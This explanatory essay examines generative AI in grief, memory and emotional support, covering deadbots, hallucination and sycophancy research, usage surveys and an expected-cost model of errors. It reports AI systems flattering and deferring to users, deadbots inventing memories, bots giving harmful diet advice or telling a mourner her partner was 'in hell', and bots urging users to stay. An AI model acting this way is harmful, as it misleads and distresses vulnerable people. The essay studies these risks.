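# Designing generative AI for grief, memory and wellbeing, where errors can cause psychological harm

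## What generative AI does in grief, memory and wellbeing

Generative AI produces new text, images, speech or video on request, and it makes mistakes wherever people use it. When an AI office assistant schedules a two o'clock meeting for three, somebody turns up late and corrects the calendar. When a chatbot that speaks as a woman's dead mother gets the mother's last wishes wrong, the daughter may arrange the wrong burial or fall out with a brother who remembers things differently, and they can no longer ask their mother what she wanted.

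The daughter's case is an example of an emotionally sensitive setting, in which a person is grieving, recalling their own past or looking for support, and the output can affect how they feel or how they see themselves. The software is often the same chatbot that drafts the person's emails.

### How a model produces something plausible and wrong

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment, until its probabilities match the patterns of the language (pretraining). The model then writes by picking one likely continuation after another. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers to instructions (supervised fine-tuning), then adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer. The model does not look anything up unless someone has connected it to a search tool or a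 set of documents.

Developers train most image generators by adding noise to millions of pictures and teaching the model to remove it. The model can then start from pure noise and a description, or from a damaged photograph, and work step by step towards a picture that fits. If someone asks it to repair a torn portrait of a woman, it fills in the missing half of her face with features typical of similar faces in its training data, which may not match how she looked.

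Language models can fabricate, which means fluently producing content with no basis in their sources. Much of the literature calls this hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it mathematically by comparing generation with a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can do this sorting if statements count as valid when the model gives them a probability above a set threshold. The researchers prove that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of sorting errors. So where no pattern separates true statements from false ones, even a model that has learned the language well will produce falsehoods. The standard example is birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of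 birthdays wrong. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it was known, it gave three different wrong dates.

Most facts about a private person's life, such as what a grandmother sang while she cooked, appear in a model's training text once at most, and usually never. Makers of memorial products therefore give the model letters, messages or recordings, which help with the facts they contain. Rebecca Nolan, who trained a bot on recordings her father made before his death, told CTV News that it described a camping trip from her childhood that never took place. She kept instructing it to use only the recordings.

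Kalai and colleagues also explain why post-training has not removed the problem. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a guess with even a slim chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. They propose changing the scoring. Some tests now work that way, including Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark, which deducts points for fabricated answers but not for refusals. On its hard factual questions, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B has the third lowest, 8%, but it is a tiny model that cannot hold much knowledge and presumably achieves this by declining to answer. Developers can evidently reduce fabrication a good deal. It is less clear whether they will do so in deadbots, since a simulated father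 who answers most questions about the past with "I don't know" may be hard to sell.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. The usual explanation is that it comes from human raters. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns their preferences, and developers train the language model to score well on the second model's ratings. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), if raters favour answers that match the premise of the question, the second model learns an "agreement is good" rule, which training then amplifies.

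*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examined where sycophancy arises in three small open models whose developers had published a copy from every training stage. Most of it was present before the models were trained on raters' preferences. One of the paper's benchmarks, which comes close to emotional support, measures how often a model validates the person, avoids direct guidance or accepts the person's framing of a problem. The pretrained models scored between 41.2% and 52.9% on this benchmark. After supervised fine-tuning they scored between 74.5% and 83.9%, and preference training then changed the scores by at most four points.

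In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families on multiple-choice questions and found that sycophancy consists of two behaviours. The first, deferring to a claim placed in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", appeared in every pretrained model. The second, dropping a correct answer because the user objects, was largely absent from pretrained models but present in every version after post-training. In Yang and colleagues' tests, however, the pretrained models gave up correct answers under pressure more often than the finished ones did. Differences in method may explain this. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues' finding concerns a bare objection, and pretrained models are awkward to test in conversation.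 Both teams used models far smaller than commercial ones, but their results still make it unlikely that better ratings alone would eliminate sycophancy.

In a conversation about the dead, fabrication and sycophancy can reinforce each other. If a mourner writes that her father must have been angry with her at the end, a sycophantic model will agree and may then invent a reason for his anger.

### What people do with these systems

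Deadbots, or griefbots, which are chatbots that imitate a particular dead person, have drawn most of the attention. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) uses a somewhat wider term from the researchers Morris and Brubaker, *generative ghost*, for a system trained on a dead person's data that can generate new content and sometimes act on its own. A relative or a company gathers texts, emails, voicemails and photographs, and the user then types or talks to the resulting system. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *From mourning to machine* gives the example of Project December, which charges $10 to simulate someone. Other people prepare their own before they die. Fortune (2024) reported that the entrepreneur Michael Bommer worked with the company Eternos on an interactive version of himself, including his voice, for his family to use after his death.

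A system's design affects the errors it can make. In Smithsonian Magazine's examples, a bot may speak as the dead person ("I remember when we went to the beach together") or about them ("She loved going to the beach with you"). StoryFile, a company Fortune also described, uses software that matches questions to clips from videos people record while they are alive. Such a system can play the wrong clip, but it cannot make up statements the person never made.

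*Beloved Afterlives* (2026), a market survey, found 29 AI afterlife services for people, 24 static memorial systems and 17 memorial or AI services for pets. The true numbers are probably higher, because the search favoured products with stable public pages and could easily miss small or app-only ones.

Writing tools attract less notice and may reach more families. Some draft eulogies and obituaries, and others turn an older person's answers to interview questions into chapters of a life story. An executive at Passare, which sells management software to funeral homes, told the Washington Post that its AI tool had written tens of thousands of obituaries in a few years (quoted in FlowingData, 2025).

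People use generative AI to restore and colourise old photographs, remove a former husband from a holiday picture, or place a dead grandfather at a wedding he did not live to see. It can also animate photographs. Deep Nostalgia, which the genealogy company MyHeritage launched in 2021, makes the faces in old family photographs blink, smile and turn their heads, using movements taken from other people.

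Some products use records of a user's past to write an account of their life for them to read. In 2024, ChatGPT gained a memory feature that saves what the user asks it to and picks up other details from conversation. Personal.AI went further, sorting a person's data into blocks by time, people, context and emotion so that they could consult a digital version of themselves. Journalling apps can summarise a month of entries.

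Many people also turn to generative AI for comfort, telling a general chatbot that they are sad or frightened, though nobody designed it as a therapist. Purpose-built mental health tools are a separate, smaller group, and the older ones worked differently. Woebot, which closed its app in 2025, relied mainly on dialogue that its staff had written in advance, so it had little room to fabricate or to respond to anything unexpected. Newer tools such as Therabot, from Dartmouth College, generate their replies, which brings a general chatbot's flexibility and errors into a clinical product.

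### How many people use them this way

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on what the survey asks. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about half of 5,119 US adults surveyed in February 2026 use chatbots. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports from the same survey that 10% of all adults, or roughly one chatbot user in five, use them for emotional support or advice, and 4% of all adults use them for companionship. The survey also found that 24% use them to create or edit images or videos, but it did not count family photographs separately. A poll by Elon University and the Washington Post, published in Newsday, found that 27% use them for "personal, emotional or social queries", but that category included looking for entertainment.

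British figures are higher. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that 33% of 2,028 people had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, though only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports 31%, but only among regular users, and it counts help with decisions as support.

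RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. A similar share, 19.8%, had received professional counselling. Of the chatbot users, 63% had told nobody, and 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers suspect that the chatbots' flattery partly explains the second figure.

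The main source on AI use in grief is Empathy's *Grief in the Age of AI*, a May 2026 survey of more than 6,000 bereaved adults in the United States, Britain and Canada. Empathy sells bereavement support, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Nearly one in four AI users in the survey had turned to AI while grieving, a third of those for emotional comfort. The survey found that 97% reported a benefit, but naming one positive effect was enough to count. The answers about limits are more informative because they run against enthusiasm for the technology. While 56% were comfortable with AI handling paperwork after a death, only 23% were comfortable with it recreating a loved one's voice. In a Canadian poll cited by CTV News, 75% did not want a chatbot made from their partner's memories and personality. Neither survey measures how many people actually talk to a deadbot, so that number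 remains a guess.

### Grief and memory in psychology

Grief researchers now regard a continuing bond, the lasting inner relationship that many bereaved people keep with the dead, as a normal part of mourning. For much of the twentieth century, clinicians influenced by Freud saw mourning as detaching oneself from the dead, and a lasting attachment as a sign of trouble. In 1996 Dennis Klass, Phyllis Silverman and Steven Nickman gathered the evidence against this view in their book *Continuing Bonds*. Nolan had such a bond with her father, and used to tell him about her life in her head and imagine his replies. She told CTV News that after she built the bot, it was as if he had left her and gone to live in a computer. It is still largely unknown whether such systems generally support a bond or displace it. *Artificial Continuing Bonds* (2025), a review of generative AI in bereavement, found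 little empirical research.

Prolonged grief is acute grief that does not ease. The American diagnostic manual added it as a disorder in 2022. An adult qualifies if the death happened at least a year ago and, nearly every day for the past month, the person has intensely longed for the dead or been unable to stop thinking about them. They must also have several other symptoms, such as disbelief, numbness or a sense that part of themselves has died, and the grief must impair their life and exceed what their culture expects. The World Health Organization's classification requires only six months since the death. Much of this is invisible to a chatbot, which may receive the same sentence about missing a mother from someone three weeks after the funeral and from someone three years after it.

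People rebuild an event each time they recall it, using fragments, general knowledge and cues from the present situation. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed this in 1932 by having English readers retell an unfamiliar Native American story. With each retelling the story grew shorter and more conventional; strange details dropped out, and canoes became boats. These were honest errors, produced by the way people ordinarily remember. For the same reason, a detail introduced from outside during recall can become part of the memory.

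### Human-centred AI

Human-centred AI means designing and judging AI systems by people's needs, control and wellbeing, and involving those people in the design. It grew out of work on human-computer interaction in the 1980s, when researchers such as Donald Norman argued that designers should start from what users are trying to do. An international standard for human-centred design followed in 1999. The label spread to AI around 2019, when Stanford University opened an institute under that name.

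The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman presented the best-known version of this idea in his 2022 book, *Human-Centered AI*. He argues that automation and human control are separate dimensions and that a good design can have a high degree of both, whereas engineers had tended to assume that more automation means less control. A phone camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but its owner chooses what to photograph, sees the result at once and can retake it. An obituary tool can work the same way if it drafts the text and the family confirms each fact before publication. A deadbot that generates a father's opinions during a conversation is also highly automated, but his daughter controls little beyond whether to keep talking.

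## Why an error here costs more than wasted time

The claim that mistakes matter more in grief, memory and emotional support than in an office rests on four premises. In ordinary tools, people notice most errors and undo them easily. In emotionally sensitive settings, errors are harder to notice and harder to undo, and they affect people who are already vulnerable. If these premises are right, two products with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm, so a developer cannot show that a memorial chatbot is safe by showing that it is as accurate as a good meeting summariser.

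### Whether people notice

People also miss errors in ordinary use. In the survey behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered fabrications, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected." Another only had their own texts shortened or rearranged, and dropped any result they disliked. That person can readily catch mistakes because they know the original. Someone reading a meeting summary can check it nearly as well if they attended, and otherwise they can ask a colleague who did.

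A mourner often has nothing to compare the output with. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a deadbot for at least a month. One woman showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The bot replied that it had been very windy that day, and that it had told her to wear her scarf but she had wrapped the scarf round her grandmother's neck instead. The woman had no memory of this, and only her grandmother could have told her whether she had forgotten it or the bot had invented it.

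People catch some errors in deadbots, mostly where they can rely on their own knowledge. Another woman in the same study told the bot that her father had never talked to her that way. But a man who noticed that his simulated uncle kept forgetting things explained the errors away as normal at his uncle's age.

Distress probably makes people worse at checking what an AI tells them, although the evidence comes from studies of grief that did not involve AI. *The Impact of Suicide Bereavement on Educational and Occupational Functioning* drew on the accounts of 460 bereaved adults. Problems with concentration and motivation were more prominent than the emotional difficulties the researchers had expected to dominate. A 21-year-old man whose partner had died less than a year earlier wrote, "I can stare at the same page, not being able to read it".

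Kark, Adams and colleagues (2022), in *Why do mothers never stop grieving for their deceased children?*, gave memory tests to nine mothers who had lost an adult child and nine whose children were alive. The grieving mothers recalled an average of 7.8 words from a list, against 12.6 in the other group. In a recognition test, they wrongly accepted 4.9 words that had not been on the list, against 0.3. A mourner who believes a fabricated detail makes a similar mistake. The groups were tiny, though, and the grieving mothers had less education and much higher depression scores, so grief may not explain the whole gap.

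The impairment is also uneven. *Widowhood Impairs Emotional Cognition Among Elderly* found that widowed older people were generally less efficient at visual search, but only those with severe emotional problems had impaired working memory. Depression has a similar effect. *Meaning-Centred Coping Predicted Lower Depressive Symptoms among Caregivers with Complicated Grief* cites meta-analyses in which major depressive episodes moderately impaired attention, memory and problem-solving. Many mourners can presumably check an answer as well as anyone, but those who are worst off are the least likely to be able to.

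Grief may also make people quick to accept signs of the dead. *An evolutionary account of vigilance in grief* (White and Fessler, 2017) reports that about half of the bereaved people in earlier surveys had mistaken some sight or sound, such as footsteps on the stairs, for the dead person. White and Fessler suggest that this vigilance evolved for people who were only missing, when overlooking a returning partner was worse than a mistaken sighting. They also surveyed 164 people who had lost a dog or cat, and found that the best predictor of such experiences was how often someone looked at photographs of the animal, though this is only a correlation. People usually realise their mistake at once, but that may be harder with a deadbot, which keeps answering, than with a brief noise on the stairs.

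*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received advice from an AI were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong. When money depended on the answer, they were more cautious and, if given the choice, asked the AI much less often. A mourner also has a great deal at stake, but it isn't a sum of money set in advance, and she may badly want the AI's answer to be true.

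### Whether people can undo it

A calendar error can be fully corrected, and so can some errors about the dead if somebody finds them early enough. A family that spots a wrong name in a draft obituary can change it in seconds, but after publication the correction has to reach everyone who read the first version. A wrong burial or a family quarrel is even harder to put right.

On Character.AI, a service where people create and talk to simulated characters, some users make bots of the dead, and some worry about the effect on their own memories. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) quotes a user warning another that the chatbot might overwrite their real memories. Another user saw nothing very new in the practice, since people have always talked at graves and imagined the replies. But a person at a grave knows that she is making up the replies herself.

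Vulnerability makes each of these problems worse. A commentary from the business school ESCP describes it as a temporary state that anyone can enter, and argues that the stress that leads people to seek reassurance from an AI also makes them worse at judging its reply. The commentary presents no new data, but the idea matters in practice because a company cannot screen out vulnerable customers when they sign up. Someone who is steady then may lose a spouse a month later.

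### What counts as psychological harm

Psychological harm means lasting or serious distress, a damaged relationship or self-understanding, or a worsened mental condition. A panic attack can count even if it passes within the hour, and so can a woman's false belief, carried for years, that her father died angry with her, even if she never breaks down over it. The definition excludes discomfort, such as irritation at a clumsy reply or an awkward moment when a simulated voice sounds wrong. Discomfort that recurs every evening for months can become harm, though there is no exact point at which it does.

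The pain of grief is different from the harm an error causes. A daughter who cries over an accurate summary of her mother's letters is grieving, and she may have opened the letters for that reason. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions*, a person who made a bot of their dead dog said it made them miss the dog but also comforted them.

To separate the two, one can ask whether the pain would have come if the output had been right. If the summary says that the mother had wanted to cut her daughter off, and the letters contain nothing of the kind, the error caused the distress. (An accurate output can do harm as well, for instance when a deadbot faithfully reproduces a cruel father, but a lower error rate would not help with that.)

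It is harder to tell whether a deadbot contributed to a condition that develops over months. In *Exploring Functional Impairment in Light of Prolonged Grief Disorder*, 117 of 1,622 people, about 7%, met a questionnaire's criteria for the disorder six months after their loss. Some deadbot users would therefore develop it even if they had never used the bot. To show that the bot contributed, researchers would need to compare users with similar mourners who did not use one.

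### Harm as users describe it

For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe negative psychological experiences they had had with an AI. Participants were adults living in the United States who understood English, had used conversational AI, and identified as having lived experience of mental health problems. The researchers recruited them between July and September 2024, almost all through UserTesting, a platform that companies use to get feedback on their products. In all, 283 people described 297 incidents, of which the researchers analysed 290 from 279 people. They sorted the answers into categories and refined the categories in three one-hour workshops with seven people who represent mental health communities.

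| Part of the taxonomy | Categories | Groups | An example from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI behaviours | 19 | Harmful or inappropriate content; manipulation and control; violations of trust and safety; inappropriate delivery | An AI gave diet plans to someone with an eating disorder |
| Psychological impacts | 21 | Relationship with AI; behaviour; negative emotions; psychological safety; mental health; identity and self-perception | A parent felt ashamed of past choices |
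| Personal contexts | 15 | Individual; psychological; context of use | A user could not afford the therapy that a chatbot recommended |

Only a few of the 19 behaviours are factual errors. The list also includes refusing to help, agreeing too readily, missing the user's mood, and being relentlessly cheerful.

The taxonomy separates behaviour, impact and context because the same behaviour can do different kinds of damage. The researchers illustrate this with short stories that combine several people's answers. John, who has ADHD, asks how to calm down after an argument with his sister, and the AI tells him to express his anger more directly. He stops trusting chatbots with personal matters. Leah, who has long struggled with her body image, asks how to regain control of her life, and the AI suggests restricting her diet and exercising for hours. Both suggestions are harmful, but Leah's pushes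 her towards the habits she is trying to break.

About half the incidents interfered with the person's daily activities. The effects lasted for months or longer in roughly a quarter of incidents and did not persist at all in 14%. These figures don't show how common bad experiences are, because the researchers admitted only people who had already had one. Chandra and colleagues defined psychological harm as any negative impact on mental or emotional wellbeing, so their incidents include some that count only as discomfort on the narrower definition, such as one participant's stress after an AI wasted their time on a task they expected it to do easily.

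In another incident, a job-seeker asked an AI to help with a résumé, and it left out key information. Most people would fix that kind of error in a minute, but this person became frustrated, then depressed, and had suicidal thoughts for days.

### The expected cost of an output

A simple formula puts the premises together. The expected cost of one output is

p × [d × c + (1 − d) × h]

where p is the chance that the output contains an error, d the chance that the user notices it, c the cost of an error that the user notices, and h the cost of one that the user does not. Developers usually publish something like p. The argument about sensitive settings mostly concerns the other three quantities.

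In this invented example, two tools each produce 1,000 outputs with a 3% error rate. One summarises meetings, and its users notice 90% of the errors. The other answers questions about a dead parent, and its users notice 20%. Assume for now that an error in either tool wastes two minutes if the user notices it and thirty if not.

| | Meeting summariser | Questions about a dead parent |
|---|---|---|
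| Errors | 30 | 30 |
| Errors noticed | 27 | 6 |
| Errors unnoticed | 3 | 24 |
| Total cost | 144 minutes | 732 minutes |

The second tool leaves eight times as many errors unnoticed and loses about five times as much time, even though each error is no worse. To match the summariser, it would need an error rate of about 0.6%. If an unnoticed error about a parent is counted as ten times as bad as one about a meeting, the second tool's total rises to 7,212 minutes, about fifty times the summariser's.

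These sums treat d and h as fixed for each tool, but both vary from person to person, and they probably vary together. Suppose half the users are calm, notice 40% of errors and lose 10 points for each one they miss, while the other half are in distress, notice none and lose 100 points for each. On average, users notice 20% of errors and lose 55 points per missed error, and multiplying these averages gives an expected loss of 44 points per error. The true figure is 53, because the people who miss the most errors are also hurt most by them. A developer who works with averages will therefore underestimate the harm.

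The formula also gives the value of noticing an error, h − c. In an office, c is close to zero, so noticing the error solves most of the problem. In grief, noticing an error can itself hurt. One participant in *Designing Conversations with the Dead* talked with a simulation of his stepfather that had the man's background right but used a greeting he would never have used. "Once it sounded off, I just couldn't get back into it," he said. Li and Lan found that memory errors could also break users' immersion, although this sometimes helped users by reminding them that they were talking to software. In grief, c may be large, small or even negative, and nobody has measured it.

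Minutes are a suitable unit for judging a meeting summariser, but the largest problem with using them here is that a week of suicidal thoughts can't be converted into minutes. Scoring everything in points doesn't solve this, because when points are added up, enough small benefits outweigh any disaster. A chatbot that saved a million people one minute each could have a positive total score even if it drove one of them to suicide.

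Severe harms therefore need a fixed limit on their probability. A developer would first rule out designs that exceed it, then use expected cost to choose among the rest. Setting the limit is a moral decision, and checking that a design meets it takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that a harm occurs in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 conversations without a single case. The résumé incident suggests that general-purpose assistants need such a limit too.

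### Objections

Errors in law and medicine are also grave, and often more so than errors by deadbots, since a wrong dose can kill. Advocates of special care in grief can accept this because they are comparing deadbots with office tools, not with legal or medical ones.

Errors here differ from those in law and medicine mainly in who can check them. A lawyer can look up a cited case, and a doctor can order another test, but no professional training covers the details of another family's memories. Even where training applies, it helps but is not a complete defence. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice lowered scores from 0.512 to 0.340 in an art task for non-experts and from 0.510 to 0.439 in a dermatology task for professionals. The tasks and participants differed, so the professionals' smaller drop does not prove that expertise protected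 them.

A second objection is that people are resilient. Most bereaved people recover without treatment, and *Speaking to No One* (2026) notes that the psychological disturbances clinicians have linked to long chatbot use do not arise in all users. Most of Li and Lan's interviewees reported relief, and many knew that they might come to depend on the bot. These are good reasons not to treat every mourner as a patient, and they mean that h is low for most people most of the time.

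The harm is concentrated in a minority, and averages hide this. In *Exploring Functional Impairment in Light of Prolonged Grief Disorder*, 11% of people whose daily functioning was already impaired before the death had prolonged grief disorder six months afterwards, compared with about 3.5% of the rest. The risk also depends on the kind of loss. Kark and colleagues cite estimates that about 10% of bereaved people develop enduring grief, but up to 94% of parents who lose a child do.

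Users sometimes see the danger to their own relatives. A participant in *Designing Conversations with the Dead* valued her conversation but feared that her brother, who was still asking how the dead woman could have done this to him, would get addicted to looking for an answer. The researchers point out that participants mostly worried about other people, which may reflect a general unease about AI more than knowledge of who is at risk. But a company that sells to the sister has no way of keeping the brother from using the product.

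A stronger objection is that psychological harm is too vague to design against. Harm depends on the person and may build up over months, and a chatbot company sees only text. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) accept this in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* and propose measuring eight AI behaviours instead. They chose behaviours that have a plausible path to harm, that annotators can define narrowly, and that show up in a single reply. Four are claims the AI makes about itself: that it is conscious, has lived a human life, has a body, or feels emotions. The other four are telling users that it needs them to stay, presenting itself as better than human company, promising to agree whatever happens, and helping someone violate another person's privacy.

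They then tested whether software could detect these behaviours. They built a two-stage detector using 47,062 AI replies, most of them harmless. A classifier that needs little compute picks out suspicious replies, and a language model judges only those. Averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of the detector's flags were correct and it caught 76% of the cases. It was weakest on claims to feel emotions. A single flag is weak evidence, and the researchers intend the detector to track patterns over time. In one set of real conversations, the flagged behaviours clustered together.

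Other researchers have tried to specify the harms themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a taxonomy of the risks of AI companions, has separate codes for users who come to see themselves more negatively and for users whose memory gets worse after the interactions. So harm can be specified, though someone still has to decide how much of it is acceptable.

The method of Akpinar and colleagues needs to change for deadbots. They left out prompts that asked for role-play, but a deadbot is always playing a role. A simulated father who says "I miss you" claims an emotion, a life and a relationship, and his daughter chose to use the deadbot for this. The detector would flag nearly every reply. A useful version would have to ignore "I miss you" but catch him begging her not to log off because he is lonely.

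## What counts as an inaccurate output

To estimate how much harm errors cause, someone must be able to tell an error from a correct output. For a meeting summary, that mostly means checking facts. In an emotionally sensitive setting, an output can also be wrong in character or tone, unsuited to the person's condition, or misleading about what the system is or understands.

| Kind of error | What the output fails to match | Who is best placed to notice |
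|---|---|---|
| Factual error | What happened | Someone with a record or a good memory of it |
| Character error | How the person it portrays spoke, looked or behaved | People who knew them |
| Unsuitable output | The condition of the person receiving it | That person, a relative or a therapist |
| Misleading self-presentation | What the system is, knows or understands | The developer |

An output can meet three of these standards and fail the other. A draft eulogy may get every date right but read like a company announcement. A list of the formalities after a death may be accurate and well written but still be the wrong response to someone who has just typed that she can't see the point of getting up.

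Misleading self-presentation overlaps with factual error but is distinct from it. "I remember the day you were born" is false when software generates it, but a system can also mislead without saying anything false, for instance by answering a question about a father's feelings as fluently as one about his job. A literally false sentence may also mislead nobody. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (Hatherley, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) draws on fictionalism, a philosophical view on which talking to a deadbot is a game of make-believe. On this view, the user treats the bot like an actor who has studied a part and isn't lying when saying "I miss you" on stage.

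The make-believe can start to feel real, though. Christi Angel, an early user whose case Hatherley and colleagues discuss, knew that she was chatting with an AI, but said "my feeling was I was talking to Cameroun", her dead partner. While Rebecca Nolan was building the bot of her father, she learned that her mother was dying, and part of her hoped that if the bot worked she would not have to lose her mother as well. A message like "I miss you" may be harmless at first but mislead the user later the same evening, if the bot has come to feel real.

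### Hard cases

*Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024), a paper on the possible designs, benefits and risks of deadbots, describes a hypothetical one that tells a son his father strongly preferred his brother, and the father's emails support this. Another hypothetical model correctly infers a dead person's sexual orientation from patterns in their data and reveals what that person had hidden all their life.

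Both outputs are factually correct, but the reply is out of character because a father who kept his preference to himself for forty years would not have announced it one evening in a chat. The way people spoke includes what they chose not to say, and a model trained on their private emails can easily miss that. Whether the reply is also unsuitable depends on whether the son had suspected the preference for years and asked directly, or had asked about a fishing trip three weeks after the funeral.

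A false but comforting line is harder to judge. Imagine a simulation of an abusive father who never apologised. It might tell his daughter "I'm sorry for how I treated you" or "I wrote you a letter of apology, but I never posted it". Both are untrue to the man, and both may comfort her. The second is the more serious error because it describes a past event that never happened, and she could search the house for the letter or tell her sister about it. The plain apology is part of a scene that she may have asked for, and it doesn't change her beliefs about the past as long as she remembers that the scene is imagined.

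Li and Lan interviewed a woman who felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said that talking to a simulation of her grandmother felt like being forgiven, though she knew it was not real.

Some errors cannot be found by checking records. The simulation of Cameroun told Angel that he was "in hell", which greatly distressed her as a practising Christian. The output was unsuitable for her, and misleading because it implied that the software had some knowledge of where the dead go. An output that one mourner dismisses can be unsuitable for another, and therapists already avoid imagined conversations with patients whose religious convictions rule out purely symbolic contact with the dead.

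Next to these cases, a correct biography with one wrong endearment sounds trivial. In practice it can end the conversation.

### Emotional fit

Jack Manning and colleagues at the University of Colorado Boulder tested how mourners respond to such mismatches in *Designing Conversations with the Dead*. Their 16 participants, aged 22 to 50, had each lost a relative or close friend. Ten chose to talk to a grandparent. Two of the deaths had happened within the past year, and two had happened over twenty years earlier.

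Participants described the dead person's personality and way of talking in a short survey. A researcher acting as operator gave the description to GPT-4, with instructions to write either as the dead person or about them. Participants met the operator at the start of a Zoom call and then typed into the chat. The operator copied each message to GPT-4, read the reply, edited it lightly where needed and pasted it back, which took 60 to 90 seconds. Each participant spent about 20 minutes with each version, in random order, and then compared them in an interview. A second researcher stayed on camera throughout.

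The difference between the two versions mattered less than the researchers had expected. Emotional fit mattered most, meaning whether the tone, wording and manner felt right, regardless of factual accuracy. The clearest example is the man whose simulated stepfather used the wrong greeting. It called him "champ", and he nearly called off the session, according to *If you could chat with an AI ghost*, CU Boulder's account of the study. Invented facts bothered participants much less. Brubaker, who also worked on this study, told the university that a bot might not know when grandma was born, but using her slang had a great effect.

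A similar error did less damage in another case, where a woman's grandmother would have called her *mija* but never the other Spanish endearments that the bot used. The woman took it "with a grain of salt" and carried on. The researchers concluded that the size of a mistake mattered less than whether it undermined the relationship the participant had come to resume. A bot could also resemble the person by accident. For a woman whose grandmother used to talk at people, the third-person version was the better likeness because it delivered monologues.

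Many participants ignored the third-person framing. The chat would open with a message such as "Your grandfather was...", and they would start typing to "grandpa". One man asked his grandfather whether he was on the right path. When the reply described what his grandfather would have said, he briefly switched to the third person ("That sounds like him") but was still drawn to addressing his grandfather directly. Nobody treated the first-person version as a narrator. This doesn't show that the participants were deceived. One woman said she did not see the chatbot as a person, "but I still say 'you'".

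CU Boulder reports that all 16 participants preferred the first-person version and would use the technology again. The paper reports more mixed responses, including that of a woman who preferred the third-person version because the first-person one was "almost too real".

The study provides little evidence about what happens when a deadbot gets facts wrong over time. Each participant had one session and no follow-up. The operator read every reply before it went out, so nobody was likely to receive a message like Angel's. Participants often asked about things they had forgotten or never known. The researchers worked from chat logs and interviews, so they usually had no independent way to check the answers either. In some cases, participants who seemed to tolerate factual errors may not have noticed them.

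Long-term deadbot users put a lot of work into the content. Li and Lan interviewed people who had been talking to theirs for up to two years. One typed out a timeline of how she and her boyfriend met and fell in love, and another listed his friend's habitual phrases. When replies felt "unlike" the person or "perfunctory", users often corrected them or changed the subject.

But users did not always want the bot to match the person as he or she had been. A woman whose father had been stubborn and stern said that she would gradually forget those sides of him, because she didn't want him to become like that. Another left her grandmother's family troubles out of the bot's instructions. A bot can therefore feel right to a user without portraying the person's character accurately. In a single session, a participant compares the bot with a memory that has had little time to change, so a poor fit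 is a reasonable sign of a character error. After a year of corrections, a simulated father may feel right to his daughter but be so much gentler than the real man that his own brother would not recognise him.

### Other design choices

Manning's team varied only one of the seven choices in Morris and Brubaker's design space, which was whether the system speaks as the dead person or about them.

| Design choice | Options | In the Boulder study |
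|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Made by the person represented, or by others, with or without permission | Made by others |
| Deployment | Begins before the death or after it | After |
| Anthropomorphism | Speaks as the person ("reincarnation") or about them ("representation") | Both, compared |
| Multiplicity | One version, or several for different audiences | Two versions for one user |
| Cutoff date | Stays as the person was, or goes on developing | One session, so no development |
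| Embodiment | Chat only, or a robot or rich avatar | Text chat |
| Representee | A human or a non-human, such as a pet | Human |

Some of the other choices change what can count as an error. If parents make a simulation of a child who died at seven and let it "age", there is no fact about what she would have thought at fifteen, and nobody knew her at that age. The simulation's outputs can then be judged only by the standards of suitability and honest self-presentation.

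Inaccuracies are easier to identify if an avatar is made before the person dies, because that person is the best judge of what it says. Hatherley and colleagues describe the journalist David Kushner, who made an avatar of his 92-year-old mother while she was alive. It spoke of sitting in her black chair under her favourite blanket, listening to jazz piano. Kushner's mother could say whether that was true, but after her death he will have to rely on his own memory.

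Morris and Brubaker suggest that making separate versions of a bot for different relatives could keep a sensitive truth from the wrong person, but those versions could also give two sisters conflicting accounts of their mother. The "Fredbot", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil made to embody the memory of his father, has a stricter design. It answers only with exact quotations from his father's letters and other papers. Like StoryFile's clip-matching software, it can't invent anything, but it could still say something true at a bad moment.

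### Felt memory

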